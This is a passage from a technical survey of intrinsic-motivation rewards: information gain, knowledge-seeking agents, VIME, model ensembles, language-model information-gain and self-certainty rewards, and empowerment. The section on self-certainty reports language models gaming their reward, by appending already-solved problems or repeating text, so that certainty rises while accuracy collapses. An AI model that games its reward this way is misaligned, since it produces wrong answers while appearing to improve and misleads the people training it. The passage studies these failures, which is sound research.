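The agent has more to learn if the coin's probability of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely at the start. Its total information gain then has no finite limit, because it can always estimate the probability more precisely. Sun and colleagues note that the total grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. Each doubling of the tosses adds only about half a bit, so the reward keeps shrinking but never runs out. Discounting later gains usually keeps the total finite even if the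 agent lives forever. Sun and colleagues also construct an exception, in which new slot machines keep appearing with so many possible outcomes that the available information grows faster than the discount can shrink it.

An unknown that changes can provide new information indefinitely. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) models an animal choosing between two patches, one of which is more likely to contain food. The animal can gather more evidence or commit to a patch and receive unreliable feedback. After each commitment, the better patch may switch. An information-maximising agent plans over its whole time budget, and each possible switch gives it something new to find out. The model calculates the value of feedback by comparing the agent's uncertainty with what it would have been after uninformative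 feedback. Without this correction, the calculation would count changes in uncertainty caused by the switch as information from the feedback.

The same accounting question arises in the tiger puzzle, where an agent that thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door can expect to gain 0.390 bits from listening once, and less as it becomes more certain. Opening a door moves the tiger at random, so an agent rewarded only for the Bayesian surprise of its observations would eventually open one to make listening informative again. If its reward also subtracted the uncertainty created by moving the tiger, it would gain nothing from this.

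### Knowledge-seeking agents

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) considered an agent that starts with almost no knowledge of its world. It has no external reward and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau describes it as halfway between Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions by considering every computable explanation of the data and giving simpler ones more weight, and AIXI, which uses weights of this kind to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

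Leike gives formal definitions of two versions. Both agents assign a weight w(ν) to every candidate environment ν and predict with the weighted average of all the candidates, written ξ. They differ in what they maximise up to some future time:

- The entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected value of −log₂ ξ(observations), which is the ordinary surprise of everything it will see.
- The information-seeking agent maximises the expected fall in the entropy of the weights w, which is the expected information gain about which environment is the true one.

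If every candidate environment is deterministic, the two agents behave identically. Each candidate permits only one observation after a given action, so H(O | Θ) is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The agent is unsure what it will see only because it is unsure which candidate is true. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents eventually do as well as the best possible policy when all the candidates are deterministic and computable.

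The two differ in random environments, because −log₂ ξ includes randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the true environment. In the four-room building, the entropy-seeking agent chooses the noise room, like any agent that maximises surprise, and the information-seeking agent chooses the coin room. Orseau acknowledged in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the 2011 agent might watch a detuned television forever.

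Leike shows that entropy-seeking can also fail when the only uncertainty within each candidate world is whether it will end. Suppose an agent considers two candidate worlds equally likely and has two actions. One action produces an observation with probability 0.1, and that observation reveals which world is true. The other produces an observation with probability 0.5, but the observation is the same in both worlds. Otherwise, the world ends and the agent sees nothing. The entropy-seeking formula gives the informative action a value of 0.432 and the uninformative one a value of 0.5, so the agent takes the uninformative action. Expected information gain ranks the actions correctly, with 0.1 bits for the informative action and zero for the other.

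*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version and proved that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. Leike contrasts this with reward-seeking agents, which may learn the value of what they are already doing and never discover that something else would have been better. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids inescapable traps. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that an agent rewarded simply for accurate predictions might instead jump into a trap where every observation is the same, since it could then predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent gives such a trap no value because it offers no information.

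### Which unknowns, and which prior

The designer of an agent rewarded for information gain has to specify what the information is about. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes agents that seek information about hidden states from those that seek it about the parameters of a world model. The choice determines whether the agent can ignore noise. If the designer treated each symbol in the noise room as a hidden state that the agent discovers by looking at the screen, every look would provide 3 bits of information, and the agent would stay there as long as an agent rewarded for surprise. Ordinary expected surprise is information gain about the observation itself.

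The model also limits what the agent can learn about its chosen unknown. Sun and colleagues give the example of an unknown number that affects the model's predictions only through its sign. The agent can learn only whether the number is positive or negative, however much evidence it collects.

Expected information gain also depends on the prior, the belief the agent starts with. If the agent began 99% sure that the coin favoured heads, it would expect only 0.025 bits of information from the first toss, even if the coin actually favoured tails. A modest reward elsewhere could then keep it from ever tossing the coin and discovering its mistake. Leike proves that badly chosen priors can make reward-seeking Bayesian agents misbehave drastically, and attributes this partly to their exploring too little to correct their initial beliefs.

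An information-seeking agent with a different prior could choose the noise room first. Suppose it began with four equally likely explanations of the screen: the symbols are random, or they follow one of three specific sequences, no two of which ever show the same symbol at the same step. It would have 2 bits to learn in the noise room and only 1 bit in the coin room. One block of 20 steps would be enough to identify the right explanation, and the agent would then move to the coin room. During that first block, an observer couldn't distinguish it from an agent that wanted to watch noise.

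## Estimating information gain in neural networks and language models

The agent in the coin room has only two possible answers to weigh, so it can apply Bayes' rule exactly. A robot that models its surroundings with a neural network is uncertain about the network's weights, the numbers that determine every prediction. Using Bayes' rule to update the probability of one setting of the weights requires dividing by a sum over all possible settings. With just 200 weights and ten possible values for each, that sum would have 10²⁰⁰ terms, and large language models have billions of weights.

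Researchers reward the agent for a quantity that is easier to compute than information gain and should rise and fall with it. Training then reinforces any behaviour that raises this estimate, whether or not the agent has learned anything.

### VIME

*VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration; Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known early estimate. Its agent's world model is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Each distribution is an independent bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. These means and standard deviations, together written φ, define an approximate belief q(θ; φ) about the weights θ. A network with 200 weights needs only 400 such numbers.

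The approximation should be as close as possible to the true posterior p(θ | D), where D is the data so far. Nobody can measure the distance directly, because nobody can compute the posterior. Variational inference gets around this with an identity:

log p(D) = L + KL[q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ | D)]

L = average of log p(D | θ) under q − KL[q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ)]

The left side of the first line doesn't depend on φ, so any change to φ that raises L must reduce the divergence from the true posterior by the same amount. Computing L requires only the network's predictions and the prior p(θ). Its first term favours weights that fit the data, and its second keeps the belief from moving further from the prior than the data justify. L is called the variational lower bound because a KL divergence can't be negative, so L never exceeds log p(D).

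The agent then goes through the following steps:

1. It acts, and stores the state, the action and the next state in a pool of recent experience.
2. It works out what its belief would become if it updated on that one transition. This gives a temporary φ′, which balances predicting the new state better against staying close to the old belief.
3. It computes the divergence KL[q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ)], the Bayesian surprise of the approximate belief.
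4. It divides this by the typical size of recent divergences, multiplies by a constant η, and adds the result to the task reward.
5. After a batch of experience, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the total rewards to improve the agent's choice of actions. The network trains on samples from the pool, which changes φ permanently.

A full optimisation in step 2 for every transition would be slow, so the agent takes a single step of size λ and approximates the divergence. Counting only the changes to the means, the approximation is

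KL ≈ ½ λ² Σ σᵢ² gᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i and gᵢ measures how strongly the new transition pulls on its mean. A transition therefore earns a large bonus if it pulls hard on weights that the agent is still unsure about.

This differs from true information gain in two ways that affect what the agent pursues. First, φ stays fixed while the agent collects a batch, which contained 5,000 samples in most of the experiments. If the same transition occurs 50 times in a batch, the agent receives the full bonus each time, even though updating φ after the first occurrence would have left less to learn from the second.

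Second, dividing by the typical recent divergence keeps the bonus from shrinking toward zero as the agent learns. After 20 tosses, an exact Bayesian agent expects almost no further information from the coin. But an agent that stayed in the coin room and divided each tiny divergence by the median of other tiny divergences would still earn about η for a typical toss. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this is harmless, because the divergences stop varying once the model has learned everything, and a uniform bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

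That argument is sound for a predictable world but weaker for a noisy one. Suppose the network predicts one value and makes a fixed allowance for error. Unpredictable outcomes then keep changing the weights long after the network has learned the average, while predictable outcomes barely change them. The divergences for both kinds of outcome shrink as the agent becomes surer of its weights, but the division cancels this, so unpredictable outcomes could keep earning more reward than predictable ones.

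### What VIME achieved

The 2016 experiments tested whether the bonus helps when task rewards are rare, and none of them included a noisy distraction. In three simulated control tasks, the agent received a reward only for driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright, or making a running robot move forward by more than five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached these goals. Agents with a bonus for prediction error also did poorly, while agents with VIME reached the goal in most cases.

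VIME also made progress on a harder task, where earlier methods with simple random exploration had made none. In this task, a two-part swimming robot had to learn to move before it could collect anything. The benefit was smaller where the task reward already guided the agent well, and there was no benefit on the simple problem of balancing a pole. Adding random noise to the rewards did not help, so the improvement probably didn't come just from making the reward less regular.

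The quality of the approximation affects how efficiently the agent explores. *VIME*'s independent bell curves can't represent a belief such as "these two weights must add up to 1, but either could be large". *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced them with a better approximation but kept the same environments, bonus formula and algorithm for choosing actions. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three test tasks because the agents estimated their own uncertainty differently.

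VIME can be confused with "variational information maximisation", a method that Mohamed and Rezende published in 2015 for estimating empowerment. Both methods use a variational bound on a quantity that is too hard to compute exactly, but VIME estimates how much information the next state gives the agent about its model's weights, while the 2015 method estimates how much information the agent's actions carry into later states. In the lever room, for example, true information gain is zero but empowerment is high.

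### Disagreement among several models

A simpler estimate uses several ordinary networks instead of one Bayesian network. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models. Each started from different random weights and trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over models i of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

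Here fᵢ(x, a) is model i's prediction of what will follow observation x and action a, and f̄ is the average prediction. The five models make similar predictions in familiar places, where they have had enough training data, but their predictions still differ in unfamiliar places because they started with different initial weights.

In the coin room, let heads be 1 and tails 0. Before the first toss, half of a large group of models might predict an average of 0.9 and half 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.16. Once nine in ten predict 0.9, the variance is 0.058. Expected information gain also falls, from 0.531 bits to 0.211, though by a slightly smaller proportion. In the noise room, models that have already learned the average all predict it, so the reward is zero. Models that haven't learned it disagree at first, but their variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of symbols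 they have seen.

The formula for disagreement doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can calculate the reward before it acts. In this respect disagreement resembles expected information gain, whereas VIME's bonus resembles the Bayesian surprise of a particular result. Pathak and colleagues could therefore calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward, without trial and error, and they trained a real robot arm to handle objects this way. Plan2Explore, published in 2020, trains an exploration policy on trajectories that the agent imagines using its world model, so the agent can head for places several steps away where its models disagree.

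On largely predictable Atari games, agents rewarded for disagreement among models' predictions explored about as well as the best existing methods or slightly better. Agents rewarded for variance in the models' errors did significantly worse. When two models are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, their errors have no variance, so the agent gets no reward even though the predictions differ.

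Disagreement can also persist, or produce too large a reward, when there is little the agent could learn. Suppose two dials each have a true value of 0 or 1, with equal probability. The first gives exact readings, and the second adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10. If half the models predict 0 and half predict 1, the disagreement reward is 0.25 for either dial, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first, even though one reading of it provides 1 bit of information and one reading of the second provides about 0.002 bits. Networks that are too simple for their task may also settle on different imperfect fits and continue to disagree however much data they receive.

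Agreement between networks doesn't guarantee knowledge either. Five networks with the same design and overlapping data can share a mistake. They can also agree on an average while the agent still has something else to learn. For example, a machine might produce either +1 and −1 or +10 and −10, with both signs equally likely. The average is zero in either case, so models that predict averages would agree from the start, even though the agent would learn which kind of machine it is from a single output.

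An ensemble can handle both the dials and the machine if each model predicts a whole distribution. The agent can then subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the combined prediction. This is the formula for expected information gain, with the models standing in for the possible answers. MAX, the method from *Model-Based Active Exploration*, measures disagreement between whole distributions in a similar way.

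Theoretically better estimates have not produced better results in practice. In the comparison by Keller and colleagues, simple disagreement gave an average gain of 19.8% across nine settings, MAX 18.0%, and a still more elaborate ensemble method called CIG 10.7%. The comparison tested how useful the collected experience was, not how accurately each method measured information, and the small gap between the first two is weak evidence that either is better.

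### Information gain for language-model agents

Language models have a kind of belief that is easier to measure, because they assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Since 2025, several research groups have used these probabilities as rewards. Most build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If every response is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

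Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, addressed this problem for agents that answer questions by searching the web over several turns. After each turn, they measure the probability that the model would give to the known correct answer if it had to answer immediately. For an answer of several tokens they use the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. The reward for turn t is the increase:

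r = p(correct answer | everything up to turn t) − p(correct answer | everything up to turn t − 1)

The last turn earns a separate reward for how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one.

The reward depends on the model's own belief, but someone else has to supply the correct answer, which makes it quite different from Bayesian surprise. Suppose the coin in the coin room really favours heads. Seeing heads would raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, for a reward of 0.4, while seeing tails would lower it to 0.1, for a reward of -0.4. Bayesian surprise would give 0.531 bits for either result, even though tails is misleading. The raw rewards are in effect a task reward given in instalments. They add up to the total rise in the probability of the correct answer, so an agent can't increase its total by losing confidence in that answer and then regaining it.

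Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and tested them on seven sets of questions. The table shows how much the models' answers overlapped with the correct ones, as an average score out of 100.

| Reward during training | 3-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

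The smaller model gained more, probably because it more often got every response to a question wrong, which left it nothing to learn from under the ordinary reward. The paper also concludes from the middle row that the agents don't exploit the information-gain reward. The scores suggest that the reward was aligned with the task in these runs, but the text the model reads before each measurement includes its own reasoning as well as the search results. A turn could earn a reward because the model had reasoned its way to a correct guess, even if the search had found nothing.

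High information gain also doesn't guarantee a good answer. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a related method for agents that read evidence over several turns, and reports the information-gain rewards from 3,972 runs. Runs with correct answers averaged 4.06, while runs with entirely wrong answers still averaged 2.10, about half as much. Runs that broke the rules for formatting an answer, and so scored nothing on the task, averaged 2.97. The paper acknowledges that the gap between correct and wrong answers may be partly because the correctly answered questions were easier.

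Other methods use the term "information gain" for different quantities. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) again measures the rise in the likelihood of the correct answer, but uses it to decide which partly finished searches to continue during training. *InfoPO* (2026) computes information gain without the correct answer, by comparing the probability the model gives to the agent's next action with and without the latest feedback. On average, this measures how much information the feedback carries about the agent's next action. Misleading feedback can change that action as much as accurate feedback does, so this reward alone can't distinguish them. *InfoPO* combines it with a reward for the outcome. It also proves that success requires some minimum total information gain, but not that this minimum is sufficient.

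*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes RLP, a method in which a model reasons before predicting the next token of ordinary text. The model is rewarded according to how much its reasoning improves the prediction of the token that actually follows. Because the text supplies the correct token, this reward doesn't require a human-written answer key.

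### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

Some methods dispense with the truth altogether and reward a language model for being confident. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced one called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty, the average over the tokens of a response of

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log₂[V p(w)], summed over every token w

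where V is the size of the vocabulary, U gives every token the same probability, and p is the model's prediction for the next token. The result is zero if the model considers all tokens equally likely and grows as its prediction becomes more concentrated. The hope is that models tend to be more confident when they are right.

Intuitor worked well at first. After training on mathematics problems without their answers, a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a standard mathematics test. Training with the answers instead raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test, which neither version had trained for, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the mathematics answers lowered it slightly.

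However, the formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so very unlikely tokens can dominate the result. Suppose a model with a four-word vocabulary gives a probability of 0.9 to its preferred word and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. Its self-certainty is 1.72 bits. If it instead gives 0.0998 to the second word and 0.0001 to each of the other two, self-certainty rises to 5.51 bits, even though the model is no more confident of its first choice.

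Zhao and colleagues found a more obvious failure when they used a fixed copy of the original model to score the responses. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. The fixed copy's predictions were very certain on this extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scores came from the current model, which changed along with the responses. Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation.

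Later results contradict that as a general conclusion. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained other models with Intuitor. In one run with a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73.43% to zero. A Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero. In another of their comparisons, accuracy dropped only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

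One of their examples shows that a model can become more certain while becoming less accurate. The model had to list the divisors of a number. Late in training, it listed and checked them repeatedly but left out 142, which it had correctly calculated earlier in the same response. Its self-certainty was higher than at the stage of training when it was most accurate. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model can raise its certainty by repeating itself.

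He et al. found the same rise and fall across a range of rewards computed from a model's own outputs. They explain it as sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever the model already preferred. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a reward for agreeing with the majority pushes the first towards 100%. Accuracy on that question then rises from 60% to 100% if the majority answer is right, and falls from 40% to zero if the minority answer is right. In their experiments, when the model collapsed depended mainly on its initial beliefs and not on engineering choices. Training on small, specialised sets of problems prevented the collapse.

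More selective rewards can delay the damage. Lu and colleagues' own method ranks the tokens of each response by certainty and compares responses at ten levels of the ranking. A response must win at eight or more levels to beat another, and must beat at least three quarters of its rivals to earn a reward. In the comparison where Intuitor fell by 7 points, this method fell by 0.7. But it still rewards relative confidence, and it cannot detect an error that the model makes confidently in every response.

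### Why certainty and learning pull apart

Kaelbling et al.'s argument against wishful thinking requires that rewards not influence how the agent calculates its belief. A reward for certainty about the tiger then gives the agent a reason to listen, since only evidence can make it more certain. VIME and the ensemble methods keep some of this protection by training the world model to fit the data and using the reward only to choose actions. Keller and colleagues explicitly block the reward from adjusting the world model, so the reward can affect the model only through the experience the agent collects.

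Intuitor removes that separation. It rewards a network for its own certainty and trains the same network to increase that reward, so the network can become more certain without receiving any evidence. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* also uses one network for both purposes, but the correct answer limits which changes in belief earn a reward.

Rewards for certainty and for learning also lead agents to seek different situations. An agent rewarded for being certain of its next observation would avoid the coin room, where an information-seeking agent starts, and choose the lever room or the pay room. This difference does not appear in Intuitor's training, because the researchers choose the questions and the model chooses only how to answer.

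R-Zero describes a system in which one model writes problems and another solves them. The solver gets a reward for giving the answer it gives most often across repeated attempts, which pushes it towards certainty. The problem-writer gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, so it searches for problems that the solver is unsure about.

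## Empowerment

Empowerment rewards an agent for having options, whereas surprise, learning progress and information gain reward it for what happens to its predictions or beliefs. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain this as preparedness: it is good for an agent to be where its actions can make a difference, whatever it turns out to need. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure this ability to make a difference. They wanted a single quantity that would apply equally to money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium.

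### Actions as messages

Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as messages that it sends into the world, and its later observations as the messages that come back. Information theory already had a measure of how much such a channel can carry, called its capacity. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; O′)

A is an action or a sequence of n actions, and O′ is what the agent observes afterwards. The mutual information I(A; O′) measures how much someone who saw only the observation could tell about the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent always took the same action, the observation would add no information about it. The formula therefore uses the action probabilities p(a) that maximize I(A; O′).

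*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes those probabilities as a device for scoring a state, and the agent doesn't have to act with them. An agent that seeks empowerment scores each state it could reach and heads for the one with the highest score. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish this potential empowerment from actual empowerment, which takes account of what the agent wants. A footballer in front of an open goal can kick the ball in many directions, but has only one real option if they want to score. Potential empowerment is hard to observe because someone watching the agent sees only what it does.

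The mutual information splits into two terms:

I(A; O′) = H(O′) − H(O′ | A)

H(O′) measures the variety of outcomes, and H(O′ | A) measures how unpredictable the outcome remains once the agent has chosen its action. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes empowerment in similar terms, as a combination of variety and controllability. The table applies the formula to the next observation in each of the four rooms, with values in bits.

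| Room | Variety | Unpredictability | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise room | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Coin room, before the first toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lever room | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pay room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the lever room, the agent gets the most variety by pulling all four levers equally often, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the lever room for every block.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Klyubin and colleagues' first example was a maze of 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent could move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 different sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits where the agent could reach only 11 cells to 5.52 bits where it could reach 46.

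### When the levers fail

Suppose each lever now fails with some probability. The effect on empowerment depends on what a failure looks like.

| Probability of failure | A failed lever lights no lamp | A failed lever lights one of the other three lamps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

If failed levers light nothing, the agent can recognise a failure. The variety of outcomes rises at first, to 2.27 bits when levers fail a tenth of the time, because darkness is a fifth possible outcome. But the outcome also becomes 0.47 bits less predictable, so empowerment falls to 1.8 bits. If a failed lever lights the wrong lamp instead, no lamp is reliable evidence of which lever the agent pulled. At a failure rate of 0.75, every lever lights every lamp equally often, and the agent has no more control in the lever room than in the noise room.

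All the levers in this example are equally reliable, so pulling them equally often is still best. If they differ, the standard way to find the best probabilities is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by making every action equally likely and then repeats three steps:

1. Work out how probable each observation would be if the agent chose actions with the current probabilities.
2. Score each action by the KL divergence from that overall prediction to the prediction for that action alone. An action scores highly if it reliably produces something that the other actions rarely produce.
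3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

The average score, weighted by the actions' probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment. The algorithm stops when this estimate barely changes.

For example, suppose three levers work perfectly but the fourth lights any of the four lamps at random. In the first round, each working lever scores 1.68 bits and the broken one 0.26, for an average of 1.32. The update raises the probability of each working lever from 0.25 to 0.296 and lowers that of the broken lever to 0.111. The estimate rises to 1.50 bits. The broken lever's probability eventually settles at about 0.005 and the estimate at 1.587 bits. This is slightly more than the 1.585 bits that three working levers alone would give, because only the broken lever can light the fourth lamp.

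### Horizon and sensors

The empowerment formula doesn't specify how many steps ahead to look or which observations count, so the designer must choose both. These choices can affect where an agent goes as much as the choice between empowerment and another reward.

One-step empowerment in a maze depends only on the walls right next to the agent. A longer horizon can give a better picture of the agent's surroundings, though it doesn't always. In the 10-by-10 maze, cells with high five-step empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells. But a movable box, which can raise empowerment nearby, makes no difference to five-step empowerment more than five steps away.

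A horizon can also be too long. If the agent can reach every cell from every other cell in the time allowed, all cells have the same empowerment, which gives the agent no reason to move. The same would happen in the four-room building if the horizon extended into the next block. The agent could then choose any room, so it could reliably bring about seven outcomes: being in the noise room, the coin room or the pay room, or lighting one of the four lamps. Its empowerment would be log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits wherever it started. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents with unlimited knowledge and power find nothing in the world worth preferring. Very detailed sensors cause the same problem. If an agent could observe a record of all its past actions, every sequence of actions would have a distinguishable result, even in an empty room.

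Klyubin and colleagues tested how sensors affect empowerment by putting a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment was highest near the box. When it could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere, because the agent couldn't tell where the box had ended up. When the box was fixed, it only blocked the agent's movement, and seeing it made no difference to empowerment.

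*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the choice of sensor in the objective, as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that an agent's empowerment over its observations is limited by what it can sense. If the agent in the lever room couldn't distinguish two of the lamps, its empowerment over observations would be 1.585 bits, although it would still have 2 bits over the lamps. Better sensors could raise its empowerment over observations to 2 bits without giving it any more control over the lamps.

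When measurements are continuous, a single action could carry unlimited information if the agent could set a position to any real number and read it back exactly. Researchers therefore assume some noise and limit the strength of the actions. For one action and one sensor with bell-curve noise, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the limit on the action's average squared size and N is the variance of the noise. The capacity is 2 bits when P/N is 15 and 1 bit when it is 3, so the agent's calculated empowerment depends partly on the assumed noise.

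### Estimating empowerment with a decoder

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has to go through every sequence of actions and every outcome. With five actions and 20 steps there are about 95 trillion sequences, and an image of 20 by 20 black or white pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this enumeration by training a neural network, the decoder, to guess the actions from the states before and after them. For any given way of choosing actions,

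I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

where q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions the agent really took, s is the starting state and s′ is the final one. The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Otherwise, the right side is too low.

In the lever room, H(A) is 2 bits when the agent pulls each lever equally often. When the third lamp is lit, a perfect decoder assigns probability 1 to the third lever, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the estimate is 2 bits. A half-trained decoder that always assigns probability 0.7 to the correct lever gives an estimate of 1.49 bits. A decoder that has learned nothing assigns probability 0.25 to every lever, and the estimate is zero.

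Training alternates between the decoder, which learns from the agent's past experience, and a second network, which learns to favour action sequences that the decoder can identify. Another output estimates each state's empowerment directly, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the search every time it moves. The method needs no model of the world because it learns from outcomes the agent observes.

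In small mazes with at most 400 states, the estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, such as the centre of a large room or near the doors between two rooms. Mohamed and Rezende then tested environments that change. In one, estimated empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened. In another, the agent built a wall to stop a flow of lava. These behaviours are sensible, but the environments were too complex for an exact calculation, so the results don't show how accurate the estimates were.

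### From actions to skills

The original definition assumes that the agent chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out regardless of what happens. But people can cross a city safely only because they react to what they see along the way. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) therefore replaced action sequences with options, which are policies that react to the state at each step and eventually stop. The method, known as VIC, measures the mutual information between the chosen option and the state in which it ends.

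The difference appears in a grid where a narrow, safe corridor leads to a dangerous open square. Some cells in the square are safe to leave only by moving left or right and others only by moving up or down, and moves sometimes fail. An agent that can't react would soon lose track of its position in the square and fall into a trap, so its calculated empowerment is highest in the corridor and it stays there. An agent that can react has the most empowerment at the centre of the square, so it would go there instead.

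In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected that reacting would make little difference in most situations. Gregor and colleagues found a large difference in grids where the agent was pushed in a random direction after each step. In a 25-by-25 grid divided into rooms, agents that committed to 25 steps in advance could reliably reach about 5 different end states, while agents that reacted could reliably reach about 46. These figures came from a version of VIC without explicit options. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that this version has a biased reward that keeps it from reaching maximum empowerment, so even the higher figure may be too low.

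Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, extended the idea to simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, picks a skill z at random at the start of each episode, and the agent follows it throughout. A network called the discriminator tries to identify the skill from each state the agent visits. The reward is

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill and q is the probability that the discriminator gives it. A separate bonus for acting randomly pushes the skills further apart. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and on several standard tasks one of the learned skills solved the task without any task reward. A four-legged robot learned many curved paths, though none of its skills made it walk in a straight line.

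When skills replace actions, empowerment depends on what the agent has learned to do as well as on what the world allows. An agent with only two skills can have at most 1 bit of empowerment in the lever room, even though the room allows 2. With eight skills, two would have to share each lamp, and the discriminator could do no better than give each of the two a probability of one half. The reward would then be log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/8) = 2 bits.

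DIAYN also keeps p(z) fixed instead of maximising over it, so it uses mutual information rather than channel capacity. Eysenbach and colleagues fixed p(z) because VIC can learn to pick the most distinctive skills more often, which gives the others less practice. In their test, VIC soon used only a handful of skills.

Finally, the agent actually carries out its skills, whereas the action probabilities in the original definition are hypothetical. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "empowerment maximisation" for two kinds of training. One trains a policy to approach the channel's capacity, as when the agent in the four-room building pulls the levers in a varied and recognisable way. The other trains the policy to visit states where the capacity is high, as when the agent chooses the lever room.

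### When empowerment is a reward on states

If the agent can see the state and already knows the world's fixed rules, its empowerment depends on the state alone. An engineer could compute it for every state before the agent acts and write the results in a table as r(s). Mohamed and Rezende treat empowerment this way, as a reward on states that any standard planning method can use. In the four-room building, the table would have 2 for the lever room and 0 for the others. An observer couldn't distinguish an agent that sought empowerment from one with an ordinary reward for being in the lever room.

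Unlike information gain, empowerment still motivates an agent that has nothing left to learn. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that this is because it depends on what the agent can do from its present state, not on its history. In their 2013 introduction, they therefore call empowerment a complement to curiosity. In the 2014 paper, they also let agents rebuild a world made of blocks. Agents with different abilities produced recognisably different worlds, because the arrangement of the blocks is part of the state and affects what each agent can do next.

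Definitions of intrinsic reward disagree about whether empowerment in a known, visible world qualifies. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes an extrinsic reward as a fixed function that doesn't depend on the agent's past experience. Empowerment in such a world fits that description, although the agent computes it internally. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy, and give empowerment as an example. Empowerment does depend on the policy in skill-based methods, where the reward changes as the skills do. But the original definition of empowerment takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so its value is the same whichever policy the agent follows. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) accordingly treats it as a property of the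 environment.

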